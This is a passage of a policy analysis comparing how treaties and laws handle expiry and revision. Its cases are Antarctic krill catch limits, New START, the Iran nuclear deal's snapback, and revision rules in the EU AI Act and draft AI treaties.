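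The main argument against sunset clauses is that a government without the votes to repeal a rule can wait for it to expire and refuse to renew it. If renewal needs a majority, that government has to persuade many others to refuse as well, but if renewal needs consensus, it can block renewal alone. It can also demand something unrelated in return for its agreement. And because negotiators choose the expiry date years ahead, they cannot know whether relations between the parties will be good enough to negotiate a renewal when it arrives.

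### Two limits on one fishery

Antarctic krill are small, shrimp-like animals that penguins, seals and whales eat. Companies turn them mainly into feed for fish farms, but also into pet food and dietary supplements (De Augustinis, 2026, *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*). The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 states and the European Union, sets the fishing rules by consensus. Nearly all the catch comes from the Atlantic side of the Southern Ocean, which the commission calls Area 48.

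In 1991 the members capped the yearly catch there at 1.5 million tonnes. They also agreed that if it passed 620,000 tonnes, they would have to set separate limits for smaller areas, so that the fleet could not take its whole catch from one place. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) explains that the 620,000 figure is the sum of the largest yearly catches taken in each part of the area, even if those peaks came in different years. It is therefore based on past fishing and not on how much krill there is.

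In 2007 the members made the 620,000 tonnes a firm ceiling, known as the trigger level. A much higher limit, now 5.61 million tonnes, will apply only after they agree on how to divide it among small management units. This rule, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01 (2024)*, has no end date, so without an agreement the catch stays capped at 620,000 tonnes. That is just under 1 per cent of scientists' 2019 estimate of the krill in the area.

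But the fleet could still have taken all 620,000 tonnes from the waters where penguins and seals feed their young. In 2009 the members adopted Conservation Measure 51-07, which set a maximum share of that total for each of four subareas. The table shows these shares and the catches in the last season under the measure and the first season without it. Each season starts in December of the previous year.

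| Subarea | Maximum share of the trigger level | Maximum in tonnes | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 25% | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 45% | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| 48.3, South Georgia | 45% | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 15% | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

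The shares added up to 130 per cent so that vessels could follow the krill from year to year. The measure seems to have worked. Between 2013 and 2024 the total catch more than doubled, but the catch around the Peninsula stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every year.

The members regarded the shares as a stopgap until scientists devised something better. Under CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2021)* (2021), they would try to update or replace the measure by the end of the season, when it would "expire if agreement has not been reached". The list of earlier versions in CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2023)* (2023) shows six renewals. The first three lasted three, two and five years, and the last three lasted one year each.

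### The krill measure lapses

By October 2024 the members were negotiating a package. A new management method would allow larger catches but spread them across small areas and the seasons, and a marine protected area proposed by Argentina and Chile would restrict fishing in some waters near the Peninsula. Most members would accept higher limits only if the protected area was adopted too. China thought the two did not have to be linked, and Russia rejected the scientific and legal case for the package.

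When the package failed, the chair proposed extending the old measure for one more year. According to CCAMLR's report of the meeting, that did not reach consensus either. China said it had not asked for the measure to expire and that expiry was "a natural outcome of its text". China and Russia both argued that the 620,000-tonne ceiling was precautionary enough. The Maritime Executive's *China and Russia threaten a fundamental principle of the Antarctic Treaty* blames both countries for the lapse, while American and Australian delegates later blamed a single member, which they did not name. Even ARK, an association of krill-fishing companies, called the lapse undesirable.

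The opponents had a reasonable complaint about the old shares. In 2022 the commission's scientists had calculated a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula subarea alone, more than four times what the measure allowed there. Most members replied that the scientists had assumed the fleet would spread out its fishing within the subarea. Because the measure was expiring, the other members had to persuade China to extend it, whereas China would have had to persuade all of them to relax a permanent one.

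Within one season, the fleet more than doubled its catch around the Peninsula, to 58 per cent of the trigger level. On 1 August 2025 officials closed the fishery four months early because the total catch had reached the trigger level for the first time (Goodman 2025, *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*, Associated Press). The final total exceeded that level by about 4,900 tonnes. CCAMLR's report of its October 2025 meeting records the scientists' finding that the fleet could not have caught so much around the Peninsula under the old measure, though sea ice and the movement of the krill may also have affected where vessels went.

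Voluntary restraint did not replace the expired rule. Some members recalled that ARK had promised to keep to the old distribution of the catch and that this had not happened. Chile said its vessels had left the Peninsula once the total catch there reached the old limit of 155,000 tonnes, but they had caught only about 4,000 tonnes of that total.

It is harder to tell whether the concentrated fishing hurt wildlife. China said the fishing had caused no ecological damage and that fleets naturally gather where the krill are. The scientists advised that the situation was "not precautionary". That is a judgement about risk and does not mean they had measured harm to penguins or whales.

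### Two years of talks, and a ceiling that held

In October 2025 many members were ready to bring back the old shares, but others called this a step backwards from the best science. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that a Norwegian plan to raise the ceiling to nearly 1.2 million tonnes failed, as did a proposal by the European Union and others to replace the lapsed measure. New Zealand complained that one member would agree to spread the catch only in return for large increases. The other members were therefore being asked to accept a larger catch to regain a protection they had before the measure lapsed.

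The consensus rule also blocked the countries that wanted to catch more krill, because they could not get everyone's agreement to raise the trigger level. Australia was "extremely disappointed" by the meeting but took comfort in having kept the ceiling.

The fishery closed early again on 12 August 2026. According to The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026), vessels had worked across a range of about 1,000 kilometres that season, and nearly 90 per cent of the Peninsula catch came after 1 April, outside the penguins' breeding season. Matts Johansen, chief executive of the Norwegian krill company Aker BioMarine, said the closure showed that the management system was working. Fish Focus' *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (2026) carried a campaign statement calling the closure a warning sign. Both views have a point, because the limit on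 the total catch had worked but there was no longer a limit on where vessels could fish. Aker QRILL, which took just over half of the 2025 catch, itself wants a rule on how the catch is distributed across areas, as part of the new management method.

The October 2026 talks ended without new krill measures or protected areas, according to Heath's *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026). However, Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement by campaigners for the protected areas, reports that China introduced its own protected-area proposal and that key members agreed to meet again before the 2027 session. A third season without the area shares began on 1 December 2026.

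The expiry date brought governments back to the subject every year, as supporters of sunset clauses would predict, and the scientists made progress on the new method. But the governments reached no agreement, because the lapse did not hurt those that had not consented.

### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. Because it had only two members, either could end it by refusing to renew. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged detailed data every six months.

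New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five years without another vote in the US Senate. In 2020 the first Trump administration sought a broader deal that covered all Russian warheads and included China, but the talks produced no agreement. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and agreed with Russia to extend it for the full five years. They completed the extension two days before the deadline. The deadline had forced a decision, but if it had fallen three weeks earlier, the treaty would probably have lapsed.

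That used up the only extension the treaty allowed. To keep it in force beyond February 2026, the two governments would have needed an amendment or a new treaty, and two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it.

The inspections ended long before the treaty did. Both sides stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The following month the two countries exchanged data for the last time. Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States 1,420. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. By January 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but it could no longer check.

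In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but they made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that this left the two countries with no agreed limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

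The six months passed without progress. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington still wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and a source told the paper that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that Russia's offer had come to nothing, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). That month Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to another Sputnik article (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National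 Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also repeated the principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won", which does not limit any weapons.

Without inspections or data exchanges, each government has to rely mainly on satellites and spies to judge whether the other is still within the old limits. Governments can count missile silos and submarines in satellite images, but they cannot easily see how many warheads each missile carries. Both countries have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so they could expand their deployed arsenals faster than by building new weapons.

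New START's sunset clause did not cause the breakdown of inspections, which happened while the treaty was in force. The United States has also left arms treaties of unlimited duration, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. But it had to announce each withdrawal, give six months' notice and defend its decision, whereas New START ended without either government having to do anything. Trump might have withdrawn from a permanent version too, though that would have been harder than turning down an informal offer.

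### Iran's timetable

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. A few days later the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Most of the restrictions in the two documents had expiry dates.

| Date | What was due to end |
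|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missile programme |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the procedure for restoring sanctions |
| January 2026 | Limit of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz |
| January 2031 | Limits on enrichment (3.67 per cent) and on the stockpile (300 kilograms) |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
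| Never | Iran's promise not to seek nuclear weapons |

Iran was very unlikely to accept these limits permanently, since no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to observe them. Critics objected that Iran could wait until the limits ended and then legally build a much larger programme. When Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable".

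This criticism was never properly tested, because Iran stopped observing the deal's main nuclear limits before they were due to expire. It began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

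The UN arms embargo on Iran did last until its expiry date in October 2020. That August, the United States proposed extending it indefinitely, which required nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting in favour. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The embargo therefore expired without Iran having to do anything.

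### Snapback: a veto that cannot save the relief

The negotiators had foreseen that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. They therefore reversed the question that the Security Council would have to answer:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that another has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief from sanctions. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
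3. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return at the end of the 30 days.

A veto could therefore end the sanctions relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, for instance, could bring the sanctions back even if the other 14 Security Council members wanted to continue the relief.

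The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, after failing to extend the arms embargo. Thirteen of the Council's members objected that the United States had left the deal and could no longer invoke it. The president of the Council took no action, and almost every other government continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. So the return of sanctions, though meant to be automatic, depended on other governments accepting that the country invoking the procedure had the right to do so.

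Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal and had a stronger claim, but their right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. That summer they offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave international inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. They decided Iran had not done enough and notified the Council on 28 August.

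On 19 September the Council voted nine to four against continuing the relief, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same numbers, so nobody had to use a veto. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

The end date meant the Europeans had to use their power or lose it. Without a deadline, they could have kept the threat in reserve while talks continued. The sunset clause therefore probably hastened the return of the restrictions.

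### Did the sanctions really return?

Iran, Russia and China said that the notification was invalid. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises, for example by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in 2023, and had not first completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes, as required. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that inspectors' reports clearly showed Iran's breaches. In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the sanctions had ended with it.

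No court has ruled on the question. The resolution's text seems to favor the Europeans, because it requires only that a participating state notify the Council of what it believes is a serious failure. The Council also held the votes the procedure calls for, which it had refused to do for the United States in 2020. Even so, governments disagree about whether the UN sanctions are binding. Russia and China can still decline to enforce them, and said they would do so. The European Union restored its own measures on oil, banking and transport within days.

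The practical effect on Iran is hard to isolate, because American sanctions had cut off much of its trade from 2018 onward. The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium, but they could not put inspectors back at the bombed sites. In early September, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on a way to resume inspections. After the sanctions returned, Iran said this agreement no longer applied, and it formally ended the agreement in November. The agency could not verify what had happened to the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium.

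### Who gained from deadlock

| Rule | What happened without agreement | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Krill shares for each subarea | The restriction lapsed | Fleets that wanted to fish more around the Peninsula |
| Krill ceiling of 620,000 tonnes | The restriction stayed | Members opposed to larger catches |
| New START | The restriction lapsed | Officials in both countries who wanted more deployed weapons |
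| UN arms embargo on Iran | The restriction lapsed | Iran and its suppliers |
| Iran's relief from UN sanctions | The permission lapsed | Governments that wanted the sanctions back |

The krill fishery gives the clearest comparison, because the same governments dealt with both limits at the same meetings and under the same consensus rule. The limit with an end date lapsed, while the catch ceiling, which had no end date, stayed in force. The ceiling also kept the damage from the lapse fairly small. If it had expired too, the fleet could legally have taken 5.61 million tonnes, nine times what the ceiling allows.

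Making the krill shares permanent would also have caused a problem, because members content with the old limit around the Peninsula would have had less reason to work on a new one, as happened with whaling. The commission could have avoided both problems by letting the permission to fish expire instead, for example with a clause closing the waters around the Peninsula to krill fishing if members failed to renew or replace the shares. Norway and China, whose fleets took more than nine tenths of the Peninsula catch in 2025, would then have had a strong reason to reach agreement, but they might also have refused to accept such a clause.

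An expiring permission puts pressure only on those who value it. In 2015 Iran wanted sanctions relief enough to give up most of its enriched uranium. By 2025 American sanctions had taken away most of the benefit, so the relief that the Europeans were threatening to end was worth little to Iran.

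## How AI laws and draft AI treaties provide for their own revision

Governments have not yet agreed on any worldwide AI limits that could lapse as the krill shares did. However, the European Union's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, and researchers have written complete draft treaties that would ban more. These texts contain detailed rules for their own revision, some of which conflict.

### Where AI red lines stand in December 2026

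Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It says the lines should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, but does not mention how governments would revise them. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

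The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration France published on 9 November, was one of two initiatives that month that addressed the same dangers without setting binding limits. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) links it to Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed, promising ways to shut their systems down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power.

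The other came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems". He also called there for talks on a legally binding agreement, but only on lethal autonomous weapons.

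### A scientific panel without a treaty

The UN has already created a scientific advisory panel on AI, although there is no AI treaty for it to advise on. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or employer. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not recommend a ban.

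Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved the whole list in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Philippine news site Inquirer quotes an American official who said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. This objection could have stopped the panel under the consensus rule of the biological weapons talks, but it did not do so here, and two Americans now serve on the panel. American opposition could still limit the panel's influence, since by its own figures the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers.

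The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first full report is due in 2027. The members expressed "broad consensus", but none had to endorse every point, so a single expert could not block a finding. They described an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, in which good evidence may come too late to act on.

The panel members' terms end in February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in its session starting in September 2027. The resolution does not state whether the mandate continues if the Assembly makes no decision.

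### The EU AI Act: easier to add than to remove

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It also has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider once a year whether the AI Act's list of banned practices needs changing, and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Adding or removing a ban requires new legislation, which the Commission must propose and the Parliament and Council must pass. Like the whaling review, the yearly review does not require a decision.

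The Commission has more power over the list of high-risk uses. It can change this list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under this non-objection procedure, one government cannot block a change alone, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. The conditions for adding a use differ from those for removing one.

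| | To add a high-risk use | To remove a high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The use must fall within one of the eight areas already on the list | Any listed use can qualify |
| Risk | The risk must be at least as great as that of uses already listed | The use must no longer pose any significant risk |
| Further condition | None | Removal must not reduce overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights |

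A moderate risk can therefore be enough to keep a use on the list but not to add a new one. Suppose officials scored risks from 0 to 10, every listed use scored at least 6, and anything above 3 counted as significant. A new use that scored 5 would stay off the list, while a listed use whose score had fallen from 6 to 5 would stay on it. The last condition makes removal even harder, because removing a use ends legal duties that protect people. The Commission would probably have to show that other laws gave similar protection or that the duties no longer achieved anything.

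Adding a new area to the list requires legislation, so the Commission could not use the fast delegated-act procedure if a serious danger appeared in an area the negotiators had not foreseen. The Commission must evaluate the need for new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The developer may still sell the model but must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold.

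*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises this threshold as static, because the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, and a fixed threshold would cover many more models. Better algorithms, by contrast, let equally capable models stay below the threshold. The criticism is only partly fair, because the Act requires the Commission to change the number by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. Raising the threshold would free some developers from their duties, but the Act makes this no harder than lowering it.

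These delegated powers last until August 2029. Their sunset clause is unusual because it then renews them automatically for five years at a time, unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on a package that relaxed some rules and tightened others.

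They postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, by a year, to August 2028. They refused to drop a rule that companies must register a system even if they believe it is exempt from the high-risk duties. They also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Users of the chatbot Grok had recently produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people.

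The package shows that written criteria do not bind the legislators who can change them. The strict conditions for removing a high-risk use apply only to the Commission's delegated acts, so the Parliament and the Council could postpone every high-risk duty by ordinary legislation without showing that any risk had fallen. The parties to an AI treaty would have similar freedom, because they could all agree to amend the treaty whatever criteria it contained.

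### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. The convention contains broad principles and no common red lines, but each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

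A conference of the parties discusses how the convention is working and whether to supplement or amend it. Each party must report on its own measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its member governments, and takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A party from outside Europe has no vote in the Committee but can still block an amendment by not accepting it. Requiring every party's acceptance is slow, but it keeps all parties under the same text.

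### A treaty draft with conflicting clauses

Some of the most detailed proposals come from people who want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

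The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. The parties would create a new agency with a technical secretariat, a conference of all the parties and an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on the Executive Council but no veto.

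*Article XIV* contains the main rules for revision:

1. The secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation, including the compute limits, if a majority of the Executive Council agrees.
2. Any party can propose an amendment to the main text. A third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must accept it.
3. If the Executive Council recommends a proposal to the parties, it counts as approved unless one of them rejects it within 90 days, much as in the procedure for changing the chemical weapons schedules.
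4. The parties hold a review conference every three years.

Another article lets the agency's Director-General change a compute limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council must seek consensus for 24 hours and can then decide by a majority of those present and voting.

The 90-day rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement that every party accept an amendment. If it applies to amendments, a government that does not object within 90 days could be bound by a major change, although the previous paragraph seems to require its acceptance. If it applies only to technical changes, it conflicts with the first rule, which lets the Council approve those without consulting the other parties. The draft also leaves out what happens after an objection. An objection to a change in the chemical weapons schedules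 only moves the decision to a larger body, but here it appears to block the change.

The draft also doesn't clearly separate changing a definition from amending the treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A narrower definition could weaken the central ban without changing the ban's wording. The draft lists articles whose definitions the secretariat can change, and the central ban is not among them, but the list is only presented as examples. "Fundamental revisions" require an amendment, but the draft does not specify who decides whether a revision is fundamental.

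The voting rules also make it harder to approve a small exception than to relax the limit for everyone. The Council needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if all 15 members vote, to let a medical project exceed the limit. It could raise the limit for everyone with eight votes, or with six if only ten members attend, the minimum for a meeting. Those six might not include the United States or China, and neither seems likely to accept being outvoted on this.

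In most treaties, an annex is easier to change than the main text. In this draft treaty, the compute limits are in the main text, and a majority of the 15-member Council can change them. Revising an annex requires both the Council's recommendation and the approval of the conference of all the parties. Moving the limits into an annex, as the drafters expect real negotiators might do, would therefore make them harder to change unless the negotiators also rewrote the voting rules.

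### Giving two governments control

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that Yudkowsky co-founded, have written a related agreement that avoids some of these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the same compute limits, but its Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China. They decide by consensus, so either can veto a change to the limits. Amendments to the main text take effect as soon as both agree. Other parties can only recommend amendments.

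The two governments could act quickly, but every other party would have to accept changes it had no vote on. Under the ordinary rules, those parties could refuse an amendment, and even the ozone treaty lets every party vote on the adjustments that will bind it. Scher and colleagues comment that revisions need substantial support from the parties, but their text requires the agreement of only two governments.

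A party could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and, during that time, handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips. After it leaves, the remaining parties could still use force to stop it from developing superintelligence. The book's draft has similar terms. These rules make it harder for a country to leave and build superintelligence, but they may also discourage governments from joining if they doubt the limits will stay reasonable.

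Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It also makes tightening them harder, and they expect models trained at the same limit to become more capable, "potentially much more". If the head of the agreement's technical body lowered the limit in an emergency and one of the two governments refused to confirm the change, the old limit would return after 30 days.

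The agreement tries to reduce the need for a lower limit by banning research that would make AI more capable or more efficient. Developers running larger permitted training projects could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would be forbidden until the technical body added it. The book's draft has no such list, and it treats a reported training run as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can give itself more time. An overworked agency might therefore let a run go ahead. Under the later agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, so overworked inspectors would delay it.

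### What number, and how often to change it?

Researchers disagree widely about the right compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set an absolute limit on training. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Even if governments agreed on a number in this range, they would probably need to correct it later.

A limit on training also has to match the rules on chips. Both superintelligence drafts let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Those chips would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22. If the parties lowered the absolute limit to 10^23 without changing the chip rule, unmonitored chips could reach it in about ten weeks. Changing one limit may therefore require changing the other at the same time.

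*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and reports two suggestions for how often to revise a threshold. One is for the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year. The other is to revise the threshold every couple of months. That would be too often for most treaty conferences, so the parties would have to delegate the decision to a smaller body.

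Their own proposal is a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable. Inspectors could then respond to a dangerous model without waiting for the parties to amend the treaty, and a safe model could proceed even if it was very large.

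Inspectors would need reliable tests, but Scholefield and colleagues note that current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. They cite an argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

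### Setting the conditions for relaxation later

Finke deals more directly with how a limit should end, proposing a five-year agreement that caps the computing power used for training. During those years, a new organisation would work out the safety conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to accept its proposals. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.

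Negotiators would find it hard to write good conditions for relaxing the cap now, and waiting would let researchers learn from several years under it. Finke considers a condition based on testing, in which people try to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In one set of trials lasting 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A condition based on the first result would have allowed the cap to be relaxed too early.

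If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted to remove the cap could therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase, so no single government could block the conditions. But if the same group could also block an extension, its members could still let the cap expire.

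The table compares these terms with those of the two superintelligence drafts.

| Draft | Who can change the limit | What applies without agreement | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A majority of a 15-member council | The existing limit | 12 months |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together, at first | The existing limit | 12 months |
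| Finke | The parties, after accepting conditions for raising it | The limit ends after five years | 4 months |

Finke bases the shorter notice period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the parties could leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The short notice would also leave the other parties little time to persuade a departing government to stay.

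### Thresholds that companies revise themselves

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions required above them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. Each company can revise its framework without anyone else's consent.

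OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. A high risk score for persuasion could no longer hold back a model, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promised to announce any such change.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, covering AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Another leading company had dropped a closely related category of risk within the previous five months.

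Finke hopes companies will develop their conditions for releasing models into tests that could be used for relaxing the limits in an international agreement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also proposes that governments build on companies' commitments. Governments that did so would need to copy the thresholds, as they stood on a particular date, into the agreement. If the agreement instead referred to each company's current framework, the companies could move the red line themselves.

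## What the cases have in common and where they differ

For each of the seven sets of treaties, the table lists the answers to the five questions from the opening section and the shortest time in which a proposal can take effect.

| Treaty | What can change | Who starts it | Vote | Without agreement | Escape routes | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | The agreed reading of a fixed ban; the text, by amendment | Any party | Consensus for a reading; acceptance by a majority for an amendment | The ban stays; temporary bodies lapse | Refuse the amendment; leave | One conference, for a reading only |
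| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agreed readings and political promises; the text, in theory | Any party | Consensus at reviews; more than 30 states can each block an amendment | The treaty stays | Decline stronger inspections; leave | No amendment since 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Limits on listed chemicals | Any party | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority of both developing and other countries | Limits stay; exemptions lapse | Leave | About 12 months |
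| Chemical Weapons Convention (schedules) | Lists of chemicals | Any party | No objection in 90 days, or two thirds | The lists stay | Leave | About 12 months |
| Whaling convention | Catch limits and other details | Any member | Three quarters | The limit stays | Object; issue research permits; leave | About 3 months after notice of the vote |
| CITES | Species lists and quotas | Any member | Two thirds | Listings stay; temporary quotas fall to zero | Enter a reservation; leave | About 8 months |
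| Krill rules, New START and the Iran deal | Whether a limit, or relief from one, continues | The calendar; for snapback, one state | Everyone's agreement; for Iran's relief, nine of 15 votes and no veto | Whatever has an end date lapses | Refuse to renew; dispute the procedure | 30 days, by snapback |

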